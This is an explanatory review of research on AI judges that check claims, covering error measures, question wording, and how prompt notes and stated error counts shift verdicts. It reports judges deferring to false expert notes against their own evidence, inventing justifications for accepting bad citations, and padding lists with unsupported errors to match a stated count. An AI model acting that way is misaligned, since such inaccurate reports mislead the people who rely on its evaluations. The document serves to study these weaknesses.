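# How Task Framing Changes the Errors AI Judges Make When Checking Claims

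## What does an AI judge do when it checks a claim, and how are its errors counted?

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads a text or a single claim, usually written by another model, and returns a verdict on it. Researchers also call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use such judges to score models on benchmarks, check summaries against their source documents, and audit the output of other models inside automated pipelines. The practice spread because human checking is slow and expensive, and models write far more than people can read. The errors these judges look for are common. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the latest models of four leading American developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on a leaderboard that the company Vectara runs for summaries of a supplied document.

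A judge also makes errors, accepting some wrong claims and flagging some correct ones. The balance between these errors depends on the judge model, the claims and the task framing. Task framing covers the wording of the question, what the judge must produce, what material it receives and in what order, and how much it checks at once. The same model, given the same text and evidence, can return different verdicts under different framings.

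### One answer and its source

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether judges are more lenient toward answers from their own model. They took questions with source passages, had a model change one fact throughout those passages, and had three models answer from the altered version. One question asked how the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut in the WNBA, the American women's league, had influenced attendance in 2024. The original passage reports a 48% rise over 2023 and a total of 2,353,735, the highest in 22 seasons. The altered passage changes the rise to 35%. An OpenAI model wrote that attendance had risen 35%, and gave the total and the 22-season record correctly.

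The judge then received the question, the answer and the original passages, with no hint that the answer had been altered. It had to return a verdict, a flag for factual error, the wrong claim, the relevant passage, an explanation and a confidence score. For this answer, a good judge flags the 35% and points to the passage that gives 48%.

An AI judge checks a claim against a reference, which can be any source text or answer that someone is prepared to trust. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a question, a reference and an answer and returns Correct or Incorrect, or Undefined if the output contains no readable verdict. Its references were worked solutions where these existed and final answers where they did not. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used a list of accepted trivia answers, and *Is this Citation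 on Point?* (Verma, 2026) used the cited page of a court opinion.

"Wrong" therefore means wrong according to the reference, which may not address the claim at all. In that case, it matters whether the task requires the source to support the claim or only not to contradict it. In one control test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges given the reference accepted all 300 clean claims, but also 42 of 300 corrupted ones. The corruptions were added statements that the reference did not address, so a check for consistency missed some of them.

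Some researchers provide a third verdict for such cases. The judges in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) sorted claims about data tables into True, False and Not Enough Information. One judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, called claims false if they involved any rounding, which the researchers had allowed so that the claims would sound natural. They changed the prompt to permit rounding, but Llama still chose Not Enough Information for 8.6% of claims. To count errors, researchers have to treat that third verdict as either accepting or flagging the claim. It counts as a flag if the question is whether the source supports the claim.

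### Three contrasts in how to set the task

The basketball answer contains three claims: the 35% rise, the total, and the record. A pipeline can present them to the judge in several ways.

In open listing, the judge gets the whole answer and must list any errors it finds. If the list doesn't mention a claim, such as that attendance rose 35%, readers can't tell whether the judge checked the claim and found it correct or never checked it. In per-item checking, the judge gets one statement and must return a verdict on it. Batched checking also requires a verdict on every statement, but the judge gets a fixed list of statements and returns all the verdicts in one call.

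Checking methods also differ in when the judge receives the claim. In direct comparison, the judge receives the evidence and the claim together and outputs whether they agree. In answer-first checking, it first receives only the passage and a neutral question ("By how much did attendance rise?") and answers 48%. The judge or a simple program then compares that answer with the claim's 35%. This order is meant to keep the 35% from influencing the judge's answer.

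Set-ups also differ in how much of an answer the judge checks at once. Holistic judging gives one verdict on the whole answer, while decomposed judging splits the answer into small claims, checks each, and combines the verdicts. This choice changes how errors are counted, even if it changes no verdict. The basketball answer is one wrong answer out of one under holistic judging, but one wrong claim out of three under decomposed judging. Error rates from the two set-ups are not comparable until someone converts them to a common unit.

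These choices combine freely. A pipeline can split an answer and then check each piece either answer-first or by direct comparison. If an experiment changes two of these choices at once, we can't tell which one caused a difference in the errors.

### Misses, false alarms and the word "positive"

An error counts as a miss when the judge accepts a wrong claim, such as the 35%, and as a false alarm when it flags a correct one, such as the 2,353,735.

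Most papers call these errors false positives and false negatives, but the meanings swap depending on what the paper has the judge look for. A reader who applies the wrong convention will mistake a lenient judge for a strict one. Verma is looking for bad citations, so a flag is the positive result and a false positive is a valid citation that the judge flagged, or a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which had models audit restaurant recommendations, likewise treats "reject" as the positive. Thakur and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepted, or a miss. "Sensitivity" also changes meaning. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), it is the share of correct responses that the judge calls correct, but when the judge is looking for errors, it is the share of errors caught.

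Error counts can mislead in two other ways. First, the labels may not cover every error the judge is asked to find. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 apparent false positives by hand and found that none was a false alarm, mostly because the judges had found real errors other than the planted one. Second, a judge may flag a wrong claim for a bad reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores the judge's stated reason, since its task makes it easy to flag a claim for the wrong reason. This was less of a problem for Chen and colleagues, who ran the same kind of check and found that when their judges caught a bad recommendation, they named the requirement it violated 98.1% of the time.

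### Discrimination and leaning

Two rates describe a judge that either flags or accepts each claim. H is the share of wrong claims it flags, so its miss rate is 1 − H. F is the share of correct claims it flags, which is its false-alarm rate.

H and F need to be read together, because a judge can get a perfect H by flagging everything or a perfect F by flagging nothing. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three judges on mathematical solutions that human annotators had verified. When the judge's context already held a finished audit and repair of some other solution, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length. The judges had become more reluctant to flag solutions, and once the faulty solutions they caught were also counted, there was no detectable gain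 in their ability to tell right from wrong.

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory for this, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out its formulas. In this theory, each claim produces some internal quantity in the judge, which can be thought of as how wrong the claim looks. Wrong claims look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge flags every claim that exceeds some threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. H can rise while F falls only if the overlap shrinks. The same confusion arose in radiology in the 1940s, when specialists disagreed about the same X-rays partly because, as later emerged, they were using different thresholds.

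Discrimination is how well the judge separates wrong claims from correct ones. Leaning is its readiness to flag. The theory gives each a formula:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The measure d' ("d-prime") is the distance in those units between the average wrong claim and the average correct claim. When d' is 0, the judge cannot tell wrong claims from correct ones. The position of the threshold relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages is c. A negative c means the judge leans towards flagging claims, and a positive c means it leans towards accepting them. Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

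This example uses invented numbers to show what the formulas distinguish. A judge checks 2,000 claims, 100 of which are wrong, once under framing A and once under framing B.

| | Framing A | Framing B |
|---|---|---|
| H (share of wrong claims flagged) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F (share of correct claims flagged) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wrong claims caught | 80 | 95 |
| Misses | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 380 |
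| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 81% |
| d' | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| c | +0.40 | −0.40 |

For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, a distance of about 2.49. For B, the values are 1.64 and −0.84, so the distance is the same. The judge therefore tells wrong claims from right ones equally well under A and B, but flags claims more readily under B. B catches 15 more wrong claims but raises 285 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra catch, so it is worth using only for someone who considers a miss at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a judge that accepted all 2,000 claims without reading them would score 95% and beat both.

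The share of flags that are right is low largely because wrong claims are rare. If half of the 2,000 claims in the test set were wrong, 94% of A's flags and 83% of B's would be right. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes the general point that this share, called precision, changes with how common errors are, whereas H and F do not, because each is a rate within one class. When most of the claims a judge checks are correct, many of its flags can be false alarms even if it had high precision on a balanced benchmark.

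When wrong claims are rare, the raw share of outputs that the judge passes or fails, which many evaluations report as their main result, is also distorted. Framing A flags 8.75% of the claims and framing B flags 23.75%, but only 5% are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that knowing both error rates is enough to remove this bias. In the notation used here, the true share of wrong claims is (flagged share − F) / (H − F), which for both framings is 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. The correction requires H and F to be measured on the same kind of claims, judged under the same framing.

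According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is unaffected by a judge's leaning only if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and yes-or-no verdicts alone cannot test that. The equal-width assumption is the more doubtful one. If it fails, d' can shift when only the threshold has moved. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 is also a problem because its z is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to the count of flags and one case to the total.

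Real judges sometimes behave like the invented one. Chen and colleagues gave five models 19 recommendation tasks, keeping the recommendations and evidence fixed while varying the attached account of how carefully the recommending model had checked its work. With the most elaborate account, and with reviews that did not name their restaurant, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The drop came from false alarms, as F rose from 39% to 60% while H stayed at 99 to 100%. Over the same change, c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, and d' rose from 2.42 to 2.68 even though accuracy fell. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the exact d' deserves little weight because, with H so close to 100%, it depends on a handful of missed items.

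Often both quantities move. Verma compared a standard prompt for checking legal citations with one that told the judge to verify support on the cited page itself. The hard cases had the right court opinion but the wrong page. From Verma's rates for court opinions one can work out d' and c:

| Judge | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% | 1.33 → 1.45 | 0.53 → 0.23 |
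| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 1.39 → 1.67 | 1.04 → 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 1.41 → 1.12 | 0.47 → −0.21 |

With the changed prompt, the threshold for flagging fell for all three judges. Discrimination rose slightly for GPT-5, rose more clearly for Claude and fell for Gemini. Temperature, the setting for randomness in a model's output, can also affect both. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models over 168,000 trials and found that raising the temperature increased discrimination and shifted the threshold.

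### Errors of different kinds

H and F are averages over claims, so two judges with identical rates can make errors on different claims. Thakur and colleagues sorted wrong trivia answers by type of error. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were under-specified, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" instead of "Edward VI". Llama-3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

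The subject matter of the claims also makes a difference. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools nine datasets of claims paired with documents. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out its reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict for 30,400 pairs, and kept the roughly 24,100 where the verdict agreed with the benchmark's label. They then reviewed 1,000 of these reasoning traces by hand and grouped them by strategy. By far the most common strategy was to find a passage that more or less directly states or contradicts the claim. Step-by-step checking was rare, at about 0.9% of cases even in the dataset where it was most frequent. The reasoning required varied considerably between datasets, and in one, about half of the claims required the judge to combine several pieces of information. The hardest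 claims are probably under-represented, because the study excluded the roughly one-fifth of pairs on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label.

They went on to train a compact judge of one billion parameters on these traces and classified its errors on three sorts of material.

In general text, the judge's most common error was accepting an unsupported claim because it used the same names and phrases as the document. One such claim was about a football manager's complaint over a free kick. This error affected 5.3% of all examples. The next most common error, failing to combine information from several sentences, affected 4.6%.

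On scientific claims, over-caution was the most common type of error, making up 41.4% of the total. In these cases, the judge required the document to state every component of a claim explicitly. For example, it rejected a correct claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. Confusion over negation or time made up another 32.8% of the errors.

In mathematics, 43.2% of the errors were failures of arithmetic. The judge had all it needed to work out that Janet makes $18 a day at the farmers' market, got the sum wrong, and rejected the claim. Over-caution accounted for a further 25.0%. (The percentages for general text are shares of all examples, while those for science and mathematics are shares of errors, so only the rankings are comparable across the three.)

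An AI judge that relies on shared wording produces misses, while being too cautious leads to false alarms. The same judge can be too lenient on news and too strict on science, and a single measure of its overall bias would hide this because the two tendencies would offset each other. Arithmetic errors are different because changing the judge's decision threshold doesn't correct its calculations.

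A one-billion-parameter model is a weak judge, and the authors acknowledge that a larger one might make different errors. But its reliance on shared wording resembles a weakness in much larger models. The 14 model configurations that Verma tested caught 93 to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37 to 61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions, where the topic and vocabulary still match. In one example, the citing text quoted a rule about reading statements in context, but the cited page was about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page explicitly stated the rule. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with a similar invented justification.

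So a framing that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Telling the judge to demand explicit support for every part of a claim would counter the most common error in general text, but would probably worsen the most common error on scientific claims.

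## Can the wording of the question alone change the verdict?

A judge that answers Yes to "Is this answer truthful?" should answer No to "Is this answer not truthful?", so a judge that says Yes to both or No to both has made a mistake on one of them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, gave such pairs to 14 judge models, and every model contradicted itself on some of them.

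### Asking whether a claim is true or not true

The judges were four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5), six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. They judged whether 1,000 answers to trick questions were truthful, whether 300 responses to harmful requests gave usable guidance, whether 1,000 texts were toxic, and whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical. Each judge evaluated every item twice, once with the positive question and once with the negated one, and each time wrote one sentence of reasoning, then Yes or No. On the truthfulness task, it had only the question and the answer, with no reference to check against.

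Hwang and colleagues computed two main figures. Inconsistency is the share of pairs in which the judge gave the same answer both times. Agreement bias is the judge's overall rate of Yes answers minus 50%, since a consistent judge says Yes to exactly one question in each pair. It equals half the gap between the share of double Yeses and the share of double Nos. A few of the judges show the range:

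| Judge | Average inconsistency | Agreement bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |

Answering at random would produce 50% inconsistency, so the two worst models did worse than chance. Qwen 2.5 3B did so mostly by answering No to everything. Llama 3.2 1B had almost no agreement bias, but only because it answered Yes to both wordings about as often as it answered No to both.

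Random variation explains little of the disagreement between wordings. GPT-5-mini's verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items across three runs with identical prompts, compared with 5.7% when the wording changed.

All the Llama models leaned towards Yes and all the OpenAI models towards No. The averages look small because they include the pairs that the models answered consistently. The published figures imply that about four in five of GPT-5's contradictions were No to both versions of the question, and about four in five of Llama 3.3 70B's were Yes to both. An unwarranted No is a false alarm when the judge is asked whether an answer is truthful, but a miss when it is asked whether the answer is not truthful. Reversing the question can therefore make the same judge look strict or lenient.

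The study does not report how often each wording gave the right verdict, so it cannot show which one to prefer. But exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so the error rate averaged over the two wordings is at least half the inconsistency rate.

The written reasoning did not prevent contradictions. One item was a response to someone asking for a plan to steal from a charity. GPT-5 answered No when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, on the grounds that the description was too vague. It also answered No when asked whether the response avoided giving concrete guidance, on the grounds that setting up a fake charity was a specific tactic.

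Rewording a question can change the verdict even without adding a negation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two responses was better, using two prompts meant to be equivalent. Each model judged 10 questions 20 times with each prompt, and the majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. This is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions and the responses were close in quality. Chance may also account for some of the five changes, since repeated runs with the same prompt differed from the model's majority verdict about 14% of the time across all 29 questions.

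### Sceptical judges and agreeable judges

AI judges rejected too many true statements in one study but accepted most of the bad work they were given in another. The two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions.

*Large Language Models are Skeptics* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2024) tested three models that are now old: Mistral 7B, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The study used 2,290 yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages, and many of the questions required several steps of reasoning. It turned each question into a true statement ("The answer to the question ... is Yes") and a false one with the answer reversed, then asked the models whether each statement was true given the passage. Both statements require the same knowledge, so a judge with no bias toward either verdict should do about equally well on both. All three models did worse on the true statements. For example, ChatGPT rejected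 the claim that quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen, but it also rejected the claim that quartz could not be useful.

The second study, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge all of the feedback as "valid" or "invalid". Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed. About 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because invalid feedback was rare, their overall accuracy still looked high.

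The table gives both sets of results in the measures introduced earlier, where H is the share of wrong items flagged, F is the share of correct items flagged, and a negative c means the judge leans towards flagging. d' and c are calculated from the published rates. The last row shows a hypothetical judge exactly at the two limits that most of the feedback judges fell within.

| Judge and material | H | F | d' | c |
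|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, statements | 73% | 57% | 0.45 | −0.39 |
| ChatGPT, statements | 78% | 47% | 0.84 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4, statements | 82% | 26% | 1.56 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4, statements with reworded input | 90% | 45% | 1.39 | −0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback | 54% | 16% | 1.07 | +0.45 |
| Judge at the typical limits, feedback | 25% | 4% | 1.08 | +1.21 |

The leanings are opposite. Two rows also show that a leaning can shift a lot while discrimination hardly changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of any judge, but it also rejected the most valid feedback, and its d' is about the same as the hypothetical judge's. It was stricter but showed no sign of being better at telling valid feedback from invalid. In the fourth row, GPT-4 first paraphrased the passage and the question, a step that Song and colleagues hoped would reduce false alarms. It did for the other two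 models, but GPT-4's false alarms rose from 26% to 45% while its misses fell from 18% to 10%.

The choice of models explains little of the conflict, since both studies used versions of GPT-4 as judges. The differences between model families that Hwang and colleagues measured are also far too small to cause it.

The answer format explains some of the lean towards negative answers. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same questions in two forms. One form asked for Yes or No, and the other asked the model to choose between two written-out options. The lean was consistently weaker with the written-out options, so part of it is towards the word "No" rather than the judgement it expresses. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in English, where models leaned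 towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more negative judgements on yes-or-no questions than on continuous scales, though its prompts asked models to simulate human responses.

The feedback judges chose between "valid" and "invalid", which may have reduced any bias towards answering "No". But removing a bias towards rejection is not enough to produce a strong bias towards acceptance.

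The task itself probably accounts for most of the rest. To accept a statement about a passage, the judge has to find support for it, sometimes by combining several facts, and if it can't, it will naturally answer "False". When the judge checks a piece of feedback, it has to find something wrong before rejecting it, so "valid" is the natural answer when it finds nothing. If so, the same weakness would cause false alarms on statements and misses on feedback.

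Some of the evidence fits this account. In the 2025 study, Song and colleagues first tested what each model knew, and found that models leaned most towards "No" on questions where they lacked the relevant knowledge. In the feedback study, more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, which suggests that many of the errors were hard to see. The account remains a conjecture because neither study gave the same judges both tasks with both kinds of answer.

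Other details of the feedback prompt may have encouraged acceptance. The prompt attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, and its worked example labelled a line of feedback "valid", although it also warned that feedback might be invalid.

### Correcting for an agreeable judge

To estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, Jain and colleagues tried several ways to correct for their judges' leniency. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of the models. A majority vote of all 14 judges only reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, partly because nearly 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing most of those verdicts reduced the largest error to 4.8 points.

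A majority vote helps little when most of the judges err in the same direction. The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges mark it invalid. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, up from 19.2% under majority voting. Choosing four as the threshold required human labels.

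Their most accurate method used the same relation as the correction for known error rates described earlier, but the researchers also had to estimate the error rates.

When 14 models judge one another, they produce 196 acceptance rates, which the method uses to estimate 42 unknowns: the true share of valid feedback for each model, and one H and one F for each judge. Many combinations fit the data, including some that reproduce the judges' leniency, so the method also needs human labels for some of the models. With no labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it matched the best vote's, and with labels for five, it fell to 1.2 points.

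This correction improves the estimate of how often a model is right, but it doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are wrong. It also assumes that each judge's H and F stay the same from one model's feedback to the next.

### Telling the judge what to expect

A prompt can also suggest what the verdict should be. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this on judges that assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could gather their own evidence by running code, querying databases, inspecting files or searching the web. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

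Each judge assessed every item three times without a hint, and the majority verdict counted. It then repeated this with a note in its instructions saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Automatic tests determined which verdicts were correct. Across five datasets combined, the false note overturned about 38% of Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Sonnet 4.6's.

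In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work. With the note, it made the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work in deference to the expert. A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classified the causes of the reversals. For the two Claude judges, the panel attributed 67 to 75% of the harmful reversals to this kind of deference against the judge's own evidence. The open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early.

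A separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6 tested the effect of the note's wording alone. The judge looked at failed attempts and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each contained. The researchers took the kinds it left unmarked without a note and measured what share it marked as present with one. If it marked two of seven kinds without the note, and the same two plus two more with it, the effect would be two out of five, or 40%.

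| Wording of the note | Share of remaining error types marked |
|---|---|
| States that the errors are present | 65% |
| Tells the judge to treat the work as already found to contain them | 46% |
| Says that a reviewer flagged the errors and that they should be verified | 22% |
| Directs the judge to check for the errors | 24% |

Asking the judge to check for errors increased the number it marked, but much less than asserting that the errors were there. The error types had no answer key, so some of the additional marks may have been correct. The difference between assertion and request is still informative, because all the notes named the same errors and cited the same expert.

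The effect also depended on the note's stated source and certainty. In further tests, it was 80% when the note cited a domain expert, 62% when it cited nobody and 38% when it cited an earlier AI judge. When the source was an automated checker, the effect fell from 62% for "definitely" to 22% for "possibly". Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 11% of correct pass-or-fail verdicts, averaged across judges and datasets.

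On four of the five datasets, false notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes claiming success. On the database tasks, the rates were 61% for claims of failure and 34% for claims of success. The exception was a set of software repairs, where claims of success overturned more. So hints of failure will usually add more false alarms than hints of success add misses.

The simplest defence was a line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. For Sonnet 4.6, this cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. However, it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the judge corrected after seeing a contradicting note, from 30% to 12%. In some of those corrections, the judge had only deferred to a note that happened to be right, but about a third of the helpful changes across the four judges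 came from checks that the judge had not made before.

### Naming an answer in the question

A question can suggest an answer without citing anyone. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to classify legal problems, financial questions and medical cases. The wording named either the right category or a wrong one, as in "Is this a consumer question?" about a problem that concerned the courts. Some versions also included a premise that drew attention to details favouring one category. Answering a yes-or-no question about a proposed category is very close to checking a claim, although these models were not judging another model's work.

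The models answered 55 to 62% of neutrally worded multiple-choice questions correctly. Naming the right category in the question raised accuracy to between 70 and 90%, and naming a wrong one lowered it for most models. A slanted premise mattered less than an answer named in the question. Mistral 7B was right 85% of the time when a misleading premise was paired with a neutral question, but 28% of the time when the question named a wrong category and there was no premise.

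On the yes-or-no questions, no model answered every version of even one case correctly. The test was severe, since each case had more than 50 versions and one wrong answer meant failure. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Most of the models were more accurate when the right answer was Yes. Mistral 7B leaned strongly towards Yes here, although it had rejected more than half of the true statements in the 2024 study. A model's leaning on one task is therefore a poor guide to its leaning on another, which is relevant to the earlier conflict between sceptical and agreeable judges.

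### Are stronger judges steadier?

Larger models handle simple rewording better. In the paired-question study, inconsistency fell from around 60% in some of the smallest models to between 5 and 8% in the largest. The trend had exceptions. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, far more often than the 7B version, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini. In *Framing QA*, larger models within a family were also generally more robust when the question named a wrong answer.

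Newer models still differ in which kind of error they tend to make, even when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3, 600 answers to very hard questions along with the verified solutions. Average accuracy was 96.5% and barely changed with the level of detail in the prompt. But detailed prompts reduced the share of errors that were misses by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. Reducing reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor this share.

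Those shares are based on only about 21 errors per judge, given 96.5% accuracy. The accuracy figure may also be too high, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the judging set-ups agreed. A mistake shared by nearly all the set-ups would therefore not be counted.

More accurate judges were not clearly better at resisting a stated belief. Without a note, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four agent judges, at 76.3%, but its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, when false notes contradicted its correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%. Familiarity may explain part of this smaller drop, because Sonnet 4.6 had produced the work being judged in two of the five datasets. The two Claude judges were more likely to be swayed in runs where they investigated for longer, while the two open-weight judges were less likely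 to be. The study did not control how long each judge investigated, so harder cases may have caused both the longer investigations and the reversed verdicts.

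## What changes when a judge lists errors instead of checking each statement?

Unlike rewording a question, asking a judge to list errors instead of judging a given statement changes its task. The task becomes larger, and the judge can go wrong in new ways.

To check the three-claim answer about Caitlin Clark by open listing, the judge has to find the statements worth checking and compare each one with the source. It then has to decide whether any mismatch counts as an error, which is not obvious for a rounded figure or a true detail that the source lacks. It also has to decide when its list is complete. In per-item checking, the judge only has to decide whether the given statement is right. Batched checking also removes the search and the decision about when to stop, but the judge has to keep several statements apart within one reply, and one verdict may influence the next.

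| | Open listing | Batched checking | Per-item checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the statements | The judge | Whoever sets the task | Whoever sets the task |
| When checking ends | When the judge stops | At the end of the list | After one statement |
| Calls needed for 20 statements | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| What it means if the reply omits a statement | The judge accepted it or never checked it | The reply is faulty | The reply is faulty |

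Open listing also needs different scores, because without a fixed set of correct statements, researchers cannot calculate F, and therefore d' or c. They report recall (another name for H) and precision (the share of listed errors that are real). They often combine the two into F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. F1 cannot show whether a judge has become better or has only changed its readiness to flag.

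### How the judge decides when to stop

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested how easily a prompt can change the length of a judge's list. The test, ErrorBench, covers grammar, not facts. It uses 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English, each with three to seven errors marked by an annotator.

Six models listed the errors they found in a text and then gave a total. The prompt had five versions. One asked whether the text had any errors, and another stated that it had some. The other three stated an exact number of errors, either the annotator's count, two more, or two fewer. The table shows how far, on average, each model's total was from the annotator's count.

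| Model | No count given | True count given | Count given is 2 too high | Count given is 2 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The annotator marked about five errors per passage. Without being given the number of errors, GPT-5.4 listed about 12 per passage and Gemini 3.1 Pro about two. Gemini 3.1 Pro must have missed more than half of the marked errors, even if every error it listed was one of them.

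When the stated number of errors rose by four, from two below the true number to two above it, the GPT and Claude models listed 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. When the stated number was too high, they listed exactly that many errors in 93 to 100% of replies. The Gemini models' lists changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 errors and never matched the inflated number. Yang cautions that this does not show the Gemini models to be more robust, since a strong habit of writing short lists would produce the same result. Stating only that errors existed had much less effect. The change was statistically clear in two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which each listed about 0.6 more errors.

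A model told the wrong number of errors can add unsupported complaints to reach that number. On a passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o listed only "theirselves", a real error, when given no count. When told there were six errors, it listed "theirselves" and five unsupported complaints, four of them about spaces before punctuation marks, but none of the other three marked errors. On another passage with four marked errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when given no count and two when told there were two.

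Telling a judge how many errors a passage contains can also make the judge look better than it is. Some evaluations score a judge by comparing the number of errors it lists with the true number, so a judge that lists four things that are not errors in a passage with four errors gets a perfect score. Yang ran a second test on 83 passages in which the models also wrote out a corrected text, so that software could compare their edits with those of two annotators. Giving the models the true count raised the count-based score by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for making the right edits in the right places by only 0.04. For GPT-5.4, the count-based score rose from 0.58 to 1.00, while the edit score rose from 0.48 to 0.55.

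The 123-passage test also scored how well the models located errors, based on their descriptions of the errors. All six models scored highest when the stated count was too low. The score weights precision more than recall, so the models may have kept their surest findings and dropped the doubtful ones. The corrected texts did not consistently show the same pattern.

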